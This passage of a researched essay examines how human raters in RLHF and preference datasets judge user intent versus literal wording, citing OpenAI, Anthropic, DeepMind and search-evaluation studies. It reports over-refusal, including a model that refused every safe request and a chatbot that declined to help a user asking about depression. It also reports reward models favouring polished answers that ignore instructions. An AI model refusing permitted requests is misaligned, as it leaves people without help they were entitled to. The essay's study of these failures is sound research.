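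The instruction was presumably meant to discourage false confidence, and a rater who rewarded hedging about a pumpkin would follow its wording but not its purpose. The researchers did not report checking whether raters did this. The raters may have rewarded caution only where it made sense, and the reward model may have exaggerated the preference, as happened with long summaries in 2020.

### Clear instructions and 73% agreement

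Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about the work. All agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 strongly agreed. Yet raters on the project disagreed on about 27% of comparisons.

These results are compatible. Two people can understand an instruction equally well and still differ over which of two stories is better. But a rater can also find an instruction clear because she has misunderstood it. If she took "mis-asked" to mean "misspelled", she would feel sure of what to do but choose the wrong answer whenever the mistake was in the question itself. The survey measured how confident raters were about the instructions, so it can't show whether they understood them the same way. Only about half the team replied, and people who found the work confusing may have been less likely to respond or may already have left.

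A more informative check would have been to show several raters the same request and ask each to write down what the user wanted before seeing any answers. Comparing their notes would have helped separate disagreements about the request from disagreements about the quality of the answers. OpenAI had collected similar notes in 2020, when raters wrote down what a summary seemed to mean before reading the original post.

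### When the correct label changed

The guidelines also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritizing them in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

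Suppose a shopkeeper asks for an advertisement claiming that her herbal tea cures colds. Answer A makes the claim persuasively, while answer B calls the tea soothing and makes no medical claims. Under the training priorities, A is better because it gives the shopkeeper what she wants. The evaluation guidelines allow a rater to prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. A false claim about a cure fails at least one of these conditions, so B is better under those guidelines. Two raters could therefore understand the shopkeeper perfectly and still choose different answers because they followed different priorities.

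Ouyang and colleagues say that they also asked raters to infer intent during training, but that they kept revising the written instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure and found confusing or inconsistent passages. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations, so it is a poor standard for checking the training labels. Anyone checking old labels would need to know which guidelines were in force at the time.

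### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI continued to ask raters to judge by intent when it compared GPT-4 with its predecessors. Raters judged answers to 5,214 user requests by whether each was what the user would have wanted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, they preferred GPT-4's answers to those of an earlier GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of requests. That percentage compares the models and does not measure how well raters guessed what users wanted. The same document acknowledges that models sometimes behaved badly on requests for which the instructions to raters were underspecified. OpenAI found such gaps partly through weekly meetings, described in its *How should AI systems behave*, in which staff answered raters' questions and clarified the guidelines.

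Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed later account in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, warning that raters may fall back on personal biases when instructions leave gaps. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers to people who had mentioned self-harm preferred answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The users hadn't asked for a number, so these raters weren't reading literally. They recognized the need for help but didn't consider where the person might live. The InstructGPT guidelines had warned against a milder version of this mistake, assuming that "football" means American football.

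Mu and colleagues describe another problem, which comes closer to following an instruction's wording without serving its purpose. They asked raters to collect four answers to each request, score them from 1 to 7, and make them diverse so that the reward model would see bad answers as well as good ones. For a safe request, the most useful bad answer is an unnecessary refusal, but only a third of the safe requests had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals rated good as rated bad, and the first model trained on it refused every safe request in the researchers' test set.

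These raters had been doing similar work under similar instructions for several months, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Four answers that differ in tone and detail are diverse in the ordinary sense. Mu and colleagues blame their own instructions, which never said how many safe requests needed a refusal. They repaired the data by hand, replacing one answer to each safe request with a refusal, and had to explain to raters, with examples, what they meant by "diverse". The faulty data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, yet they found the problem only after a full training run, much as OpenAI had in 2019.

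Their alternative was to rely less on raters. A language model checks each answer against narrow yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A formula weights the results and adds them to the reward model's score. The largest checking model averaged 93.6% agreement with the researchers' own labels, far above the usual agreement on which of two answers is better, but these yes-or-no judgments are much easier. In the researchers' evaluation, a model trained this way refused about 3% of safe requests, while one trained on the repaired data from raters refused about 15%.

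The method is less useful for requests whose meaning is unclear. Mu and colleagues say it suits behavior that they can break down into explicit rules, and is harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used the method since GPT-4, and suggests combining it with human feedback on more nuanced qualities. Whether an answer serves what the user meant is usually one of those qualities.

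OpenAI has since described the behavior it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the first version as high-level guidelines for raters. OpenAI has said that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the document, which amounts to telling readers to interpret the rules in light of their purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Raters' mistakes may be part of the reason, but a model can also fall short because the reward model generalized incorrectly from accurate ratings.

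## From general preferences to written rules and scored rubrics: Anthropic, DeepMind and later projects

When raters misapply a guideline, the obvious remedy is to write a more detailed one. Since 2021, projects have given raters guidance ranging from a single question to a long manual with worked examples. Raters generally agree more when the guidance is more detailed, but much of the improvement seems to come from having less to infer.

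### Anthropic's raters and their own idea of "helpful"

Anthropic gave its raters some of the loosest guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, because they wanted to test training methods. Raters chatted with the model about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

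The researchers later judged about 320 of these comparisons and matched the raters about 63% of the time. With two options, that is a kappa of about 0.26, roughly half the 0.54 that OpenAI's closely supervised summary raters had reached with researchers. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

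They had chosen not to filter raters by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. They also found it easier to spot-check raters' writing than their choices, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

Agreement scores were a poor way to pick raters for this task. When Bai and colleagues had raters review each other's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated answers. Gold items weren't suitable either, since every conversation was different and the models kept changing.

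Some of the disagreement behind the 63% figure may come from the researchers' mistakes rather than from raters misreading requests. Unlike OpenAI's raters, these raters had written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to guess.

Raters also invented many of the requests for the job. In a message to selected raters, Anthropic suggested asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or for a text in capital letters. Someone who asks for exactly two bullet points to test whether the model can do it wants exactly two, so the literal and intended readings of such requests favor the same answer.

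Anthropic published a page of expanded instructions for its raters, and some of it required them to infer what a user wanted. It explained that a user describing a difficult personal situation might want empathy, while one with a practical question probably wants a concise answer. The same page contained a much more mechanical warning that the model had no internet access and often made up websites, so raters should be very suspicious of links. Yet Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Some of those choices may predate the page, and the researchers had not expected much fact-checking. Still, raters could have avoided this mistake by clicking the links, without having to work out what a user meant.

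Most of the other disagreements were probably less systematic. The largest reward model was trained on the raters' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. A model can only learn regularities in people's choices, so this suggests that many of the raters' departures from the researchers' standard differed from rater to rater and partly canceled out.

### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

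Anthropic's data can't show whether longer guidelines would have helped, because the company didn't assign raters to different guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment on a different task in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. All the posts were hard cases on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

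One group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech. One of these two had detailed guidelines, and the other had only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one.

| What annotators worked from | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
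| Their own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose greatly with the detailed guidelines but did not measurably change with the short definition, which still left each rater to decide what counted as abusive. Raters given the definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters who went by their feelings, so Röttger and colleagues concluded that the raters with the definition had probably fallen back on their own views.

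An instruction to judge by what the user meant is about as short as that definition and leaves at least as much open. Raters given only that line would probably also fall back on their own habits of reading. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters also had examples and a chat room, so they fell somewhere between the two groups.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about guidelines. Only the group with detailed guidelines was explicitly asked to set personal feelings aside, so some of the gain may come from that request. More importantly, Röttger and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed with each other, but did not report how well they agreed with the people who wrote the guidelines.

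It is also easier to write rules for hate speech than for intent, because a guideline can list protected groups and specify how to treat a slur or a joke, but can't list everything users might want. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even for hate speech, guidelines can only approximate a judgment on every possible case, and annotators must use their own judgment to fill the gaps. They mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

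Projects usually deal with gaps through practice. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes how traditional projects have new annotators label a few documents and compare their work with the correct answers. If an annotator gets something wrong, the project corrects either her understanding or the guidelines.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

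DeepMind used two rating tasks for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good behavior down into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters about one rule at a time. In the other task, raters simply chose the best of several replies.

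Before starting, each rater did five to ten practice tasks that the researchers had written, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one. The researchers also mixed in comprehension checks, a kind of gold item with a clear answer. For the tasks of choosing replies and rating rules, they kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of these checks.

When Sparrow's raters chose the best of three replies, they still agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.44. The 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's training raters works out to a kappa of about 0.45. The tasks were different, so tutorials may have helped Sparrow's raters reach that level, but they didn't eliminate disagreement. Glaese and colleagues describe the agreement as fairly low.

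Raters agreed more when they applied specific rules than when they applied a general one. When they judged whether a conversation broke a general rule against harmful statements, alpha was 0.37 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46). When they judged the same conversations against specific harm rules, and the researchers merged the results into a single verdict on whether any rule had been broken, alpha was 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59). The merged figure may slightly overstate agreement, because two raters who saw violations of different rules would count as agreeing.

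Asking raters about a specific rule probably helps partly because it reminds them what to look for more effectively than listing the rule in their instructions does. In another task, raters tried to get Sparrow to misbehave. Those aiming for harm in general rarely got it to give financial advice, even though their instructions listed all the specific rules as examples of harm. Raters assigned the financial advice rule got it to give such advice much more often.

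This matters for guidelines about intent, which raters usually weigh alongside other considerations before making one overall choice. Asking raters a separate question, such as what the user was trying to achieve, might work better than adding another paragraph of advice, though Glaese and colleagues didn't test this.

Agreement also varied between rules. Glaese and colleagues single out the rule against microaggressions for low agreement, while the general harm rule was in the middle of the range. A narrow rule can therefore still be hard to apply consistently. A microaggression often looks harmless in writing, so a rater has to imagine how the person hearing it would take it. A rule against claiming to have a body requires much less imagination, although some statements it covers could still be ambiguous.

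Even the people who wrote the rules sometimes had trouble applying them. In one conversation, a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and says they want someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replies that it can't feel love, and that the user wants a man, which it clearly isn't. One of the rules forbids assumptions about the user, and one researcher thought the reply assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The first researcher agreed and called the conversation pretty good, but another then noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it has no gender. A rater working alone would have had to notice all of this herself.

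Narrow rules also miss some harms. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, they found a kind that none of the specific rules covered. Raters who were asked only about specific rules would have had nowhere to record these harms.

An answer can also satisfy most of a rule without helping the user. In one of the paper's examples of avoiding harm, a user who has felt sad for weeks asks whether they might be depressed. Sparrow says that it isn't a doctor and can't help, and offers to talk about something else. This obeys the ban on medical advice but skips the second half of the rule, which says to suggest asking a doctor instead. A rater who checked only for medical advice would pass it. DeepMind's separate ratings of the best reply could still count against such an answer, but for those the rater again made one overall judgment.

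### Scoring whether advice meets the user's goal

Ariel and Laban (2026) tried to write rules for something much closer to intent. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, they built a benchmark for advice that sounds supportive but doesn't give users what they asked for. They wrote 230 requests, on subjects from debt to divorce, and scored 4,134 answers from 18 models. They also hired two lay raters through the crowdwork site Prolific to score 191 of the answers independently. The raters received descriptions of each score and worked examples, and took a comprehension check.

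Each answer gets a score from 0 to 3 on up to three scales:

- **Goal fidelity** is how far the answer advances the user's stated goal. An answer scores 0 if it abandons the goal, 1 if it mentions the goal without offering anything usable, 2 if it offers some usable advice but leaves out something critical, and 3 if the user could act on it.
- **Feasibility acknowledgment** is how the answer handles a hard fact that makes the obvious advice wrong, such as a missed legal deadline. It scores 0 for ignoring the fact, 1 for playing it down, 2 for naming it as a real barrier, and 3 for adjusting the advice to fit. Raters skip this scale if there is no such fact.
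- **Displacement severity** is how far reassurance has replaced useful content, from 0 for not at all to 3 for almost entirely. A high score is bad.

| Weighted kappa on 191 answers | The two lay raters | Lay raters' average and the authors | The two authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fidelity | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Feasibility acknowledgment | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Displacement severity | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

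The lay raters agreed with the authors about as closely as the authors agreed with each other. Their kappas are well above those from projects in which raters chose the best of several answers, but the figures are not directly comparable. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses by penalizing each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts only a ninth as much as a three-point one. The answers also came from models of very different quality, which makes agreement easier.

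Agreement was lower on a narrower set of answers. Ariel and Laban had two human raters score 80 answers to a different set of requests, of which only six turned out to be displaced. Weighted kappa was 0.60 for displacement severity and only 0.31 for how far the answer validated the user.

Scores that agreed closely could still lead to different conclusions. In the sample of 191, on requests designed to provoke displacement, the displacement rate of small open-weight models was 42.9% by the authors' scores and 33.3% by the lay raters' scores. The lay raters' scores gave the same rate for large open-weight models, so they showed no difference between the two groups, though the samples were small.

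### Did the raters learn to infer intent?

The worked examples seem to teach something the definitions leave out. In one, a user with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. One answer names some and mentions the debt in passing. The other names none, explains that the debt costs $2,880 a year in interest, and recommends paying it off first.

This is a divergent item, since only the first answer does what the words ask. The written definition of goal fidelity seems to favor that answer, because it requires progress on the specific thing the user asked for, "not a reframed goal". But Ariel and Laban give the first answer 2 for goal fidelity and the second 3, because the second serves the user's underlying financial interest. A rater who had only the definition could reasonably have reversed the scores. The example shows raters that Ariel and Laban want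 the intended reading, or at least their version of it, which someone who had already decided to buy coins might dispute.

It is less clear that raters had to work out any intentions themselves. Under Ariel and Laban's full manual, raters receive a written statement of the user's goal and a list of the hard facts that apply before they see the answer. If they think of another hard fact, they flag the request rather than score the answer against it. For the cryptocurrency request, the list would include the debt. The lay raters worked from materials derived from this manual. If those materials also gave the goal and the facts, someone else had already done most of the interpreting.

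The manual also has raters identify the type of request, because the type can reverse the correct score. For example, one user is furious that a coworker took credit for her idea, and says she wants someone to hear her, not advice. A purely sympathetic reply gets full marks, but the same kind of reply to someone who needs help paying the rent would fail. Knowing the type of request saves the rater from having to work out whether the user wants sympathy or advice.

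Other parts of the rubric replace judgment with features raters can see. A rater who is unsure how to score displacement mentally deletes every purely emotional sentence. The score is 0 or 1 if what remains is still a solid answer, and 3 if almost nothing remains. Likewise, "talk to your doctor" with no other useful content gets 1 for goal fidelity, except in an emergency, when telling the user to get help immediately gets 3.

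These checks work because Ariel and Laban thought about what users need and chose features that usually accompany it. Raters can apply the checks without repeating that reasoning, which helps consistency. But they may also apply a check where it no longer fits, much as OpenAI's raters may have rewarded hedging about a pumpkin.

The checks still leave some difficult judgments to the rater. In one case, a user has had chest pain for three days that gets worse when lying down. The manual doesn't treat this as an emergency, so an answer that mostly says to see a doctor scores only 1, partly because it ignores what the link to lying down suggests about the cause. Most lay raters would need the worked example to know that. In another case, a 60-year-old with $40,000 in savings asks whether they are on track for retirement, and the answer opens with long reassurance before giving specific, usable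 advice. Deleting the reassurance leaves a good answer, which suggests a displacement score of 0 or 1. But the reassurance takes up about 40% of the text, and Ariel and Laban score it 2 because that is close to half. Conflicts like this may help explain why raters agreed least on displacement, the scale with the most mechanical test.

Another convention requires raters who hesitate between two neighboring scores to choose the lower one. This could raise agreement without improving anyone's understanding, because two raters who are unsure for different reasons will often give the same score.

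Ariel and Laban could test how well their raters infer what users want, because they wrote the requests and know what each imaginary user wanted. They could give one group of raters the goal statement, the list of facts and the request type, and another group only the request. If the second group scored the answers nearly as well, they would have learned from the examples to recognize what users want. If they did much worse, the high kappas would mostly reflect information that raters of real requests don't have.

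## What raters disagree about: studies of two public preference datasets

Raters of real requests usually see only what the user typed, and they often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such disagreements in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed most often because their tastes differed, especially about how long an answer should be. About a fifth of the disagreements involved requests that could reasonably mean more than one thing, and these are the first place to look for literal readings.

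### How the researchers chose and coded disagreements

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters, from a pool of 189 recruited on Prolific, judged each pair and said whether one answer was significantly better, one was slightly better, or the two were tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and Scale AI supplied its roughly 1,000 raters. Three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between two answers as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

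The researchers kept the pairs on which raters preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. This left 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes, and three of them then coded 50 more from each. One disagreement could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
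|---|---|---|
| Request underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

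Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preference rather than rater error. Even the disagreements in the last row aren't all due to carelessness, since two raters can notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters. Refusals are much more common in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test for harmful answers.

These causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and the coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59 on both datasets. This measure is strict, because it counts two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. The samples were also small. With 100 examples, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

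### Two ways to pretend to be a database

One HelpSteer2 request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that shows the prompt "postgres=#" where users type commands. One answer was a first-person description of a PostgreSQL server designed to be robust and scalable. The other was an agreement to pretend, followed by the database's prompt and the question "Now what?"

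Both raters had to guess what the user wanted, and they guessed differently. A rater would prefer the self-description if they thought the user wanted a description in character, and the prompt if they thought the user was about to type commands. The second guess is probably right, since people often write requests like this to set up a simulation. But real servers don't praise their own design, so the literal words "pretend you are" favor the prompt too, and the rater who chose the self-description wasn't clearly reading literally.

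A better example of a literal reading involves the MultiPref prompt "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One answer said the expression was impossible to evaluate, while the other offered an interpretation. The user almost certainly meant 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20. A rater could prefer the refusal only by reading the garbled text literally. Zhang and colleagues list this example as a disagreement about what the model can do, so their category for underspecified requests doesn't include every conflict between literal and intended readings.

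Some disagreements about complexity may also be disagreements about intent. Another MultiPref user had "overheard" the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. That person is probably a beginner, and a rater who noticed this might mark down an answer that mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Underspecified requests account for a fifth of the disagreements, or roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are not far from the 10% share of divergent items assumed in the earlier example of a literal rater, but they measure something different because they include cases like the PostgreSQL request, where neither rater was clearly literal, and leave out every divergent item on which the raters agreed.

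### When every rater reads literally

If all four raters had read the dinner request literally and chosen the dry bake, Zhang and colleagues would never have seen it. Suppose each rater reads a divergent item literally with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The probability that four raters disagree is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

The disagreement rate is 34% whether one rater in ten reads literally or nine in ten do. It reaches 87.5% if raters are evenly split, and zero if all of them read literally. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't show whether most raters read literally or only a few do.

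Many published datasets leave out disagreements among their raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters compare each HelpSteer2 pair directly, and found a weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair, and dropped pairs where those three differed widely or where there was no overall winner. This filtering alone raised kappa to 0.878. If three out of four raters had read a request literally, this procedure would have discarded the fourth rater's judgment. A larger successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering.

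### Requests with one right answer

People agree much more when researchers remove the room for interpretation. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In 319 of them, the researchers tried to make the wrong answer look better. For example, they might pair a weak model's answer to the right instruction with a more polished answer to a similar but different one.

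For 80 of the pairs, Zeng and colleagues asked two people which answer followed the instruction better. The two agreed on 94% of these pairs, including 57 of the 60 misleading ones. The paper contrasts this with agreement of 66% and 63% in two earlier benchmarks, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench.

LLMBar's judges were co-authors who had not built the pairs, so they probably took more care than the average contract rater. Their question was also easier, because they didn't have to decide which answer was better overall. Most importantly, Zeng and colleagues had rewritten or discarded every pair without an objectively better answer, which would have removed most requests whose literal and intended readings conflict. The 94% agreement rate shows that attentive people can apply a clear instruction consistently, but it is weak evidence of how well they infer what an unclear one means.

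Zeng and colleagues also used LLMBar to test a reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human choices. The model picked the answer that followed the instruction in 70% of ordinary pairs but only 38% of misleading ones, which is worse than guessing. AlpacaFarm's raters may have rewarded polished answers that ignored the request, which is nearly the opposite of reading it literally, or the model may have amplified a mild preference for polish.

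### Does agreement fall as requests become more open?

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful breakdown of rater agreement by kind of task. Sixteen raters who had passed an entry test judged 1,752 pairs of answers to 438 instructions, with four raters on each pair. The table shows how often one rater's choice matched the majority of the other three.

| Kind of task | Agreement |
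|---|---|
| Reasoning about numerical data | 74.3% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% |
| Answering a question from a supplied text | 71.9% |
| Checking facts | 71.0% |
| Rewriting | 69.9% |
| Classifying | 69.8% |
| Writing something new | 66.3% |
| Summarizing | 63.4% |
| Combining several documents | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Answering a question without a supplied text | 59.5% |

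Agreement is generally lower on more open-ended tasks. Lyu and colleagues explain that answers to these tasks can differ in content, detail and tone at once, and raters weigh these differently. With about 160 pairs per category, gaps of a few points mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real.

However, the openness of a request doesn't fully explain why raters agreed more on some kinds of task than others. They agreed more on writing tasks, which included a very open request for a poem about tacos, than on questions with factual answers, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. Perhaps both models usually got the facts right, so raters chose by length and detail. On these questions, always picking the shorter answer matched the majority 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a rater did.

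Even on numerical tasks, agreement was 20 points below LLMBar's. A task with one correct result can still have two good answers, and so can a coding task where raters can run the programs. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts tried the programs in 470 conversations and preferred the same one 83.2% of the time. Often both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently.

Lower agreement on open tasks doesn't mean that more raters read them literally. An open task such as writing a taco poem can have an obvious purpose, and a narrow one such as the dinner request can still have a literal meaning that differs from the intended one.

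### Telling raters who is asking

Raters might disagree less if they knew more about the user. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of annotators thought knowing a task's purpose would help them. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving some raters invented details about the user. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", a rater might learn that the user has high blood pressure.

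When raters judged the same answers with these details, agreement rose by three to five points for each of three pairs of models, but none of the increases was statistically significant. When the models had the details too, agreement rose by three to nine points, and the largest increase was significant. The highest agreement was 76%. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of three raters who chose the most popular option, so raters choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie.

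Raters also explained their choices in writing. When they had the extra details about the user, they cited superficial qualities such as style and length less often. But they had first checked each answer against every detail, and this step may have changed their reasons as much as knowing about the user did.

### What raters say about their choices

Written reasons could show whether a rater judged by literal wording or by intent, but the options researchers offer are often too broad to tell. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters could say that an answer was more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better for some other reason. A rater who judged by literal wording and one who judged by intent could both choose "more helpful" and mean different things.

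Raters' written comments are more informative. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared short stories written by AI models. Five preferred one story, but another reader rejected it as "a step by step of the prompt given". That reader evidently thought a good story should do more than carry out the request. The five who preferred it may have liked its faithfulness to the prompt or just thought it was better written.

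No study of raters who compare AI answers appears to have sorted their reasons into literal and intended readings. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest, but its 104 annotators judged how harmful social media posts were, writing at least 50 words about each judgment. The researchers designed the posts to look like ordinary opinions while echoing hostile rhetoric that some readers would recognize. Two coders classified what 240 of the explanations treated as evidence. Among annotators who went straight to labeling, 40.8% of explanations relied on the literal wording alone, compared with 12.5% among annotators who had first talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic.

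The 40.8% is not an estimate for contract raters. Nobody had told these annotators to infer what each post's author meant, the posts were deliberately misleading, and only 24 people wrote the explanations that the coders read. The chatbot conversation also encouraged annotators to draw on their own lives, which is different from working out someone else's intention.

Annotators who had talked with the chatbot relied less on the wording, but they also agreed less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 for them and 0.11 for the others. Both values are close to zero because Munir and colleagues chose posts that would divide people, but the chatbot group's labels were also more spread out by another measure. Annotators who stick to the wording all have the same evidence, while those who look beyond it may each find something different, which could explain the lower agreement. A guideline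 that gets raters to look past the wording could therefore lower their agreement, and a company that tracked only agreement might think their work had gotten worse.

Other evidence suggests that raters don't always follow the wording of their guidelines either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with human raters on several scoring scales, including HelpSteer2's verbosity scale. The AI judges came closest to the raters when a score's description named something visible in the answer, and did worse when its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits. The AI judges may have read the scale literally while the raters followed unwritten conventions, but the AI judges' reluctance to give top scores could also have contributed to the disagreement.

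Raters' explanations are also limited because people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred raters' rules from their choices. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. A language model marked features of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had changed the subject. The researchers then found the combinations of features that best predicted when each rater would call a conversation unsafe, and compared them with those that best predicted safety experts' labels.

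Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the researchers attribute these objections to ambiguous instructions.

Researchers could use the same method on requests with explicit limits to look for raters who judge by literal wording. Because the method compares each rater with experts, it could detect literal reading even if every rater did it, as long as the experts judged by intent.

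## Comparing raters with the person who asked: evidence from search

Comparing raters with experts can't reveal a misreading that both groups share. Only the person who wrote a request knows what they meant by it. AI companies often can't ask that person, but search researchers sometimes can. They pay raters (usually called assessors or judges) to decide how relevant web pages are to a query. In some studies, the person who posed the query judges the same pages. The results suggest that outside raters often misjudge what the asker wanted, although askers make mistakes too.

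### People judging their own searches

An experiment at Google comes closest to the way raters compare AI answers. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid raters submitted from their own search histories. Each query's owner and five other raters then compared two sets of ten results for it. Nothing on the screen told owners that a query was theirs. All raters had to pick the set they would prefer if they were the user issuing the query. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters much the same advice for borderline cases.

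In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of search results worse. In one, they dropped the third word of each query, so that "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" brought up results for "Chase Freedom double warranty". In all five, owners preferred the better set more strongly than the other raters did. Both groups came from the same pool and had the same instructions, so the difference probably came from what owners knew about their own queries. Owners might also have recognized results they had seen before, but they still did better than the other raters when neither set resembled Google's usual ranking.

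"Better" here meant closer to Google's own ranking, which is better only on average. An owner who chose the other set wasn't necessarily wrong.

A sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Raters had disliked the change in earlier tests, while measurements of users' behavior were much more neutral. Outside raters disliked it again, but owners were roughly neutral, like the users. If the owners and users were right, the outside raters shared a mistake. Chouldechova and Mease admit they can't make a convincing case, and they couldn't disclose what the change was.

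### Authors, experts and outsiders

The person who asked may judge results better than a rater because they know what they want or because they know more about the subject. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) helps to separate these explanations by using three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were neither topic authors nor experts.

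Agreement between the three groups was low. Chouldechova and Mease report that query authors agreed more with the other experts than with the outsiders, so expertise accounts for part of the gap. But even people who knew the subject and the task often disagreed with the query author about which pages were relevant. Some of this disagreement was probably inconsistency, since people also disagree with their own earlier judgments.

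Changing the judges had small but consistent effects on the scores and rankings of search systems. Bailey and colleagues concluded that outsiders may not be able to replace topic authors and experts. The US standards institute NIST lists the same paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), with a differently worded abstract that says outsiders may be able to replace them, with some caution. Both abstracts say the topic authors' judgments are preferable.

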